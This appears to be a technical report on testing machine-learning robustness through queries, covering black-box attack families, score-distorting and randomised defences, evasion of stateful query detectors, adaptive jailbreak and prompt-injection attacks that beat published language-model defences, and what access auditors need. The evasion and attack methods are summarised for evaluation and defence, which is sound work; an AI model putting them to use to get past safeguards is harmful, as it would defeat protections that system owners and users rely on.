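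Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. The ten extra steps added at most 2.4 percentage points on this measure, and neither version was consistently better. The rates for four-bit weights are consistent with a test of 300 requests. In that case, the fall from 9.0% to 6.7% would be seven requests, or about one standard error if the two results were independent. On a different measure, whether the answer opens with a refusal, the all-layer version made the model with four-bit weights and activations slightly worse, at 33.3% instead of 31.7%.

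The all-layer steps also barely changed the undisturbed model, whose perplexity on ordinary text moved from 9.4069 to 9.4067. Some of the difference after rounding may therefore come from a few weights crossing a rounding threshold. Liu and colleagues did find that ten zeroth-order steps gave lower average attack success than ten more gradient steps and used about a third of the memory.

Liu and colleagues prove that one small zeroth-order step reduces the average rise in loss under random noise, provided the first stage ended exactly where the gradient is zero. Neither their proof nor their experiments cover a deliberate attacker. The researchers tested rounding and random noise, but not jailbreaks optimised against the new model or fine-tuning meant to remove its safety training.

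## Measuring robustness through queries

If a tester finds a perturbation y within the budget ρ, the worst-case loss is at least f(x, y). If the tester finds no damaging perturbation, a stronger attack may still succeed. The accuracy a system keeps under attack is therefore an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower that limit. A certificate gives a lower limit, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

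### What a search can establish

When answers are noisy, a search tends to overestimate the loss of the attack it selects, because it keeps the candidate with the highest measured loss and so favours candidates whose noise happened to be high. If 1,000 candidates all have the same true loss and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the highest measurement will exceed the true loss by about 0.16. The tester should measure the chosen attack again with fresh queries and report only that result.

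A search that has stopped improving has not necessarily reached the maximum. In the earlier three-class example, the lower peak passes any stationarity test because a projected step from there returns to the same point, yet its loss is 0.81 below the worst case. An estimated gradient can also be zero because the loss is flat or because rounding hid the difference in loss. If the loss were strongly concave with τ = 1, a gradient of length 0.1 would put the attack within 0.1²/2 = 0.005 of the maximum, but no such bound holds for a deep network.

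### Families of query-based attack

Some attacks estimate a gradient and follow it. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) changes one input value at a time, NES (natural evolution strategies) averages over random Gaussian directions, and SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) shifts every value at once by a random plus or minus step. Zhang and colleagues tested Purify++ with SPSA at 1,280 queries. If all 1,280 went into one central-difference estimate for a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate would point about 65 degrees away from the true gradient, so a model can pass such a test simply because the estimates are rough.

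Square Attack uses random search, so it needs no gradient and isn't affected when the gradient vanishes or jumps. It picks a random square patch of the image, pushes the colour values inside it to the edge of the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if it improves the attacker's loss. The changes are large, so rounding rarely hides them. Guo et al.'s PuriDefense places Square Attack at the forefront of score-based attacks.

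Label-only attacks start from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as a heavily altered picture, and move it towards the original until the label is about to change back. They then search along the boundary between labels for a point closer to the original. HopSkipJump, a leading example, estimates which way the boundary faces by checking the labels of random points near it. The attack succeeds once the distance to the original falls below ρ. These methods take many queries, but distorted scores don't affect them.

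### Budgets and success rates

Black-box attacks quickly fool undefended models. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) attacked an undefended ResNet-18 on the 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that the model classified correctly. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. SimBA is an older random search, and RIBA is the paper's own method.

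| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

A budget of 8/255 per value allows much larger perturbations than the length limit of 64/255 used in earlier sections. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, about seven times that limit.

Attacks that only see labels need more queries, especially if they must produce one particular wrong answer. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives 10,000 to 50,000 queries as typical for that task. On ImageNet, with each pixel value changed by at most 16/255, starting the search from an attack built on another model cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12.

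Average query counts depend on how the tester counts failures. *STROKE* (2026) reports success within 5,000 and 10,000 queries and counts each failed attack as using the full limit. If half of the attacks succeed after 100 queries and the rest fail at 10,000, the average is 5,050 with failures counted this way and 100 over successes alone. Neither figure describes a typical input, so the success rate at several query budgets is more useful.

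Query attacks make adversarially trained models look much more robust than they are. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared query attacks with AutoAttack, a standard suite that uses the model's gradients. The query attacks were allowed 1,000 queries per ImageNet picture, and changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value. SignFlip, in the last column, uses only the model's predicted labels.

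| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| Swin-L, a large transformer | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

Djilani and colleagues report results for all three attacks on seven models. On these models, Square broke 32% to 41% as many images as AutoAttack, and SignFlip broke 5% to 10% as many. A tester with only labels and 1,000 queries might conclude that the hardened ResNet-50 withstands 96% of attacks, even though a stronger method breaks 44% of the images. Square succeeded 79% of the time on an undefended ResNet-50, so an attack that works well on ordinary models can still miss most of a hardened model's weaknesses.

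### Hidden gradients and distorted scores

Some defences change what a tester can observe without changing which inputs fool the model. Let A be the set of perturbations within the budget that produce a wrong label. A defence that changes the scores but not the labels leaves A unchanged. It makes members of A harder to find but does not improve the model's worst-case robustness.

Older image defences often hid gradients by accident. One randomised averaging defence kept 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet under the gradient attack its designers chose as a test. *Square Attack* (2019) reduced those figures to 15.8% and 0.4%. Another defence, BaRT, applied a series of random transformations to each image and was reported to have 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) traced much of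 this apparent gain to a test that only approximated the transformations' gradients, and found a stronger attack by using the exact gradients.

Newer defences distort scores on purpose. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, divides the model's margin L, its score for the top label minus the runner-up's, into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each:

reported margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L.

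With τ = 1, an attack that lowers the true margin from 2.7 to 2.4 raises the reported margin from 2.3 to 2.6, so an ordinary search rejects it. The attacker can search for higher reported margins instead. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this, but Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat it by reversing direction whenever the search stalled, which reduced accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

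Fu and colleagues propose breaking the reported margin into many short, disconnected pieces, so that a better attack sometimes scores higher and sometimes lower. This defense withstood their own adaptive attacks better than AAA did, but they acknowledge that it has no effect on label-only attacks because it doesn't move the boundary between labels.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, go further and choose the returned probabilities so that their slope points away from the true one. The top label stays the same, and repeated queries give identical answers, so averaging doesn't help. The paper claims that the defence provably slows attacks, but its main theorem shows only that the defence raises an upper bound on how large the attacker's gradient can remain after a number of steps. Fast progress is therefore no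 longer guaranteed, but it is still possible.

Distorted scores also harm legitimate users of this report's methods, since a defender who trains a front end on them would follow the false slope too. A defender can quickly check for distortion by comparing the scores with label changes along a few directions. If the reported margin keeps rising while the input approaches a point where the label changes, the scores are unreliable for training.

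### Randomised answers

Random answers hinder every family of attack. If each measured loss has noise of standard deviation 0.05 and a candidate improves the true loss by 0.02, a single comparison picks the wrong candidate 39% of the time. Averaging 25 answers for each candidate reduces this to 8% but takes 25 times as many queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested a defence that randomises a network's internal features. It found that averaging 5 or 10 answers weakened but did not eliminate the protection, even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

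Guo and colleagues' analysis of PuriDefense explains why averaging works. The two queries in a finite difference usually pass through different purifiers, which adds noise, but on average the estimate still equals the gradient of the mean loss over all purifiers. The noise slows the attack, but it still moves toward an input that fools the purifiers on average.

Randomness makes some failed attacks almost uninformative. When Chen and colleagues tested randomised language-model defences, they let the attacker add 20 tokens. They distrusted the high robustness they measured because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into one that a safety detector should pass.

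Noise can also make a system look weaker than it is. If every answer has a 2% chance of being wrong regardless of the attack, a search that stops at the first wrong answer will "succeed" within 100 queries 87% of the time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) therefore judges each attack after it is finished by rerunning the defence on it, 50 times in the main tests. For one defence, this took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes to repeat the whole evaluation. When it rejudged attacks from an earlier method, robust accuracy was substantially higher than first reported. Other errors have made defences look stronger than they are. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later experiments found that researchers had overestimated the robustness that diffusion purifiers add.

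The right threshold depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An input that fools the system 5% of the time is nearly harmless if the attacker has one attempt, but over 20 independent attempts it has a 64% chance of working at least once.

### Detecting repeated queries

Query attacks send many nearly identical inputs, which a model's owner can look for. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to detect them, and also introduced attacks that disguise the similarity. A typical system reduces each query to a short list of features and rejects it if its distance from a stored query is below a threshold. Blacklight, a well-known example, cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

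In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng (2023) used early queries to learn the detector's threshold for rejection, then kept later queries just far enough apart. Attack success against recent detectors rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Tightening the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more legitimate customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which look alike even when nobody is attacking the model. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) likewise attributes the false alarms to comparing queries one pair at a time. The 2026 paper also describes an earlier defence, Boundary Detection, which flags accounts when many of their queries leave the model nearly undecided between two labels, a sign that someone is close to a working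 attack.

When queries trigger a detector, the tester learns about the detector rather than the model. The tester should report blocked inputs separately instead of counting them as inputs the model withstood. Ideally, the owner exempts the tester's account from detection, so that the tester can measure the model alone and then the whole system.

These measures still improve security. Detection gives the owner time to suspend an account, and slowing an attack makes it more expensive. But at the earlier GPT-6 Luna rate, an attack of 10,522 queries costs only about $1, and a defence that requires ten times as many queries raises that to about $10. The higher cost deters someone who wants to evade a spam filter thousands of times, but hardly matters to someone who needs one fraudulent document to pass. Neither measure does much against an attack that is built on another model and succeeds within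 a dozen queries.

### What adaptive testing found in 2025 and 2026

Language-model defences have repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. When they adapted each attack to the defence and searched much harder, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt stopped all but about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search beat them over 95% of the time. Participants in an online competition of more than 500 people also broke both, with 265 and 178 successful attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a separate 2025 study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half of the time against each of the eight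 prompt-injection defences tested.

Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. Some of their attacks also used gradients, and they deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so an outsider with a small budget might do worse. The competition and the adaptive search are still strong evidence that hiding the weights would not have stopped attackers from breaking these defences.

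Small mistakes in a test can make a broken defence look sound. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter for improbable text, and succeeded 88% of the time with up to 100 steps. When they ignored the filter while optimising the attack, success fell to 8%. When the attack text split into different tokens during the search and the final test, success fell to 9.3%. One variant succeeded 42%, 82% and 4% of the time in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

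### A test protocol

1. Choose the inputs, the budget ρ, the number of queries and the definition of success before starting. Otherwise the tester can keep adjusting them until the result looks good.
2. Use at least one attack from each family, with several random starts, and adapt each attack to any known defence.
3. Add attacks built on other models, including robust ones. Djilani and colleagues found that BASES, which combines such models with query feedback, broke 1.26% of pictures on Swin-L when it drew on ordinary models and 12.55% when it included robust ones. Square managed 8.65%.
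4. Plot the share of inputs broken against the number of queries. A rising curve means that the budget ran out too soon. A flat one means only that this method has little left to find. On the robust ResNet-50, raising the budget of TREMBA, another combined attack, from about 4,000 to 16,000 queries lifted its success only from 3.56% to 5.24%, far below AutoAttack's 44%.
5. Run the same attacks on a similar open model, where gradient attacks can show how much they miss.
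6. Remeasure every success with fresh queries, and report confidence intervals.

Testing with a very large ρ also helps check the attack itself. When the budget lets the attacker turn any image into plain grey, a working attack should succeed on nearly every image, so a lower success rate means the attack is faulty.

### An example with 200 inputs

Suppose a tester picks 200 inputs that a hosted classifier gets right and runs three attacks on each, with two random starts of up to 5,000 queries each. That takes at most 200 × 3 × 2 × 5,000 = 6 million queries, which would cost about $600 on Luna and take ten hours at 10,000 queries per minute. The table uses invented results to show how many inputs the attacks had broken by each point.

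| Queries per start | Gradient estimates | Square | Label-only | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 21 | 44 | 9 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 52 | 30 | 61 |

Together the attacks break 61 inputs, or 30.5%, nine more than Square alone. The label-only attack is still breaking new inputs quickly, so it should get a larger query budget next time. If it had broken more inputs than Square despite having less information, the tester would have had reason to suspect that the scores were distorted.

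The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 24.5% to 37.2%. It estimates how often these attacks, at this budget, would break similar inputs. Other attacks might break more, so the system's true vulnerability could be above the upper end. Likewise, if these attacks break none of 200 inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that they would break fewer than 1.5% of similar inputs, but can't conclude anything about other attacks.

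Calibrating the query attacks on a similar open model gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable inputs they miss. Suppose that gradient attacks break 88 of 200 inputs on the open model, and the query attacks find 40 of those 88, or 45%. If the query attacks also find this share on the hosted system, where they broke 61 of 200 inputs, the true number of vulnerable inputs there is about 61/(40/88), or 134. Uncertainty in the 45% alone gives a range of 109 to 172. The estimate could be badly wrong if the hosted system has defences that the open model lacks, but it is a better guide than treating the other 139 inputs as safe.

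To find out whether a new front end helps, the tester should rerun the attacks against it on the same inputs. Suppose 45 inputs now break, including 6 that didn't before, while 22 that used to break no longer do. The improvement is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13. Comparing the same inputs gives a narrower interval than drawing a fresh sample would.

### How much access auditors need

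*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are too weak a basis for judging important systems. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. Many query attacks are also slow substitutes for gradient attacks, which an auditor with the weights could run directly. Queries don't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can also change the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. With deeper access, auditors can also perturb a model's internal values or fine-tune it to see whether harmful abilities return.

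Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to test a system from outside. The same training data or code can produce models that behave differently, so inspecting those materials doesn't establish how the finished system behaves, while querying it provides evidence about that particular system. Outside tests also protect trade secrets and work on different models without redesign. They agree that such access is sometimes insufficient, for example when an auditor needs to know what the developers intended.

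They also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose the legal presumption is that a system is acceptable unless more than 20% of inputs are vulnerable. If exactly 20% were vulnerable, an attack that found every vulnerable input would break 61 or more out of 200 in fewer than one in a thousand tests. An auditor who breaks that many can therefore reject the presumption, even with imperfect attacks, because missed vulnerabilities only lower the count. But if the developer has to prove that fewer than 20% are vulnerable, no number of failed attacks is enough. Queries can provide much better evidence that a system is unacceptable than that it is acceptable, so the access an auditor needs depends on who has the burden of proof.

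Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors deeper access without leaking a model. Auditors could run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality rules, much as nuclear inspectors do. Late in 2026, two developers moved toward the second option. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, where three of Casper's co-authors worked in 2024. For robustness testing, such assessors would benefit most from gradients, undistorted scores and an account exempt from query detection, which would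 let them calibrate query attacks on the deployed model instead of an open substitute.
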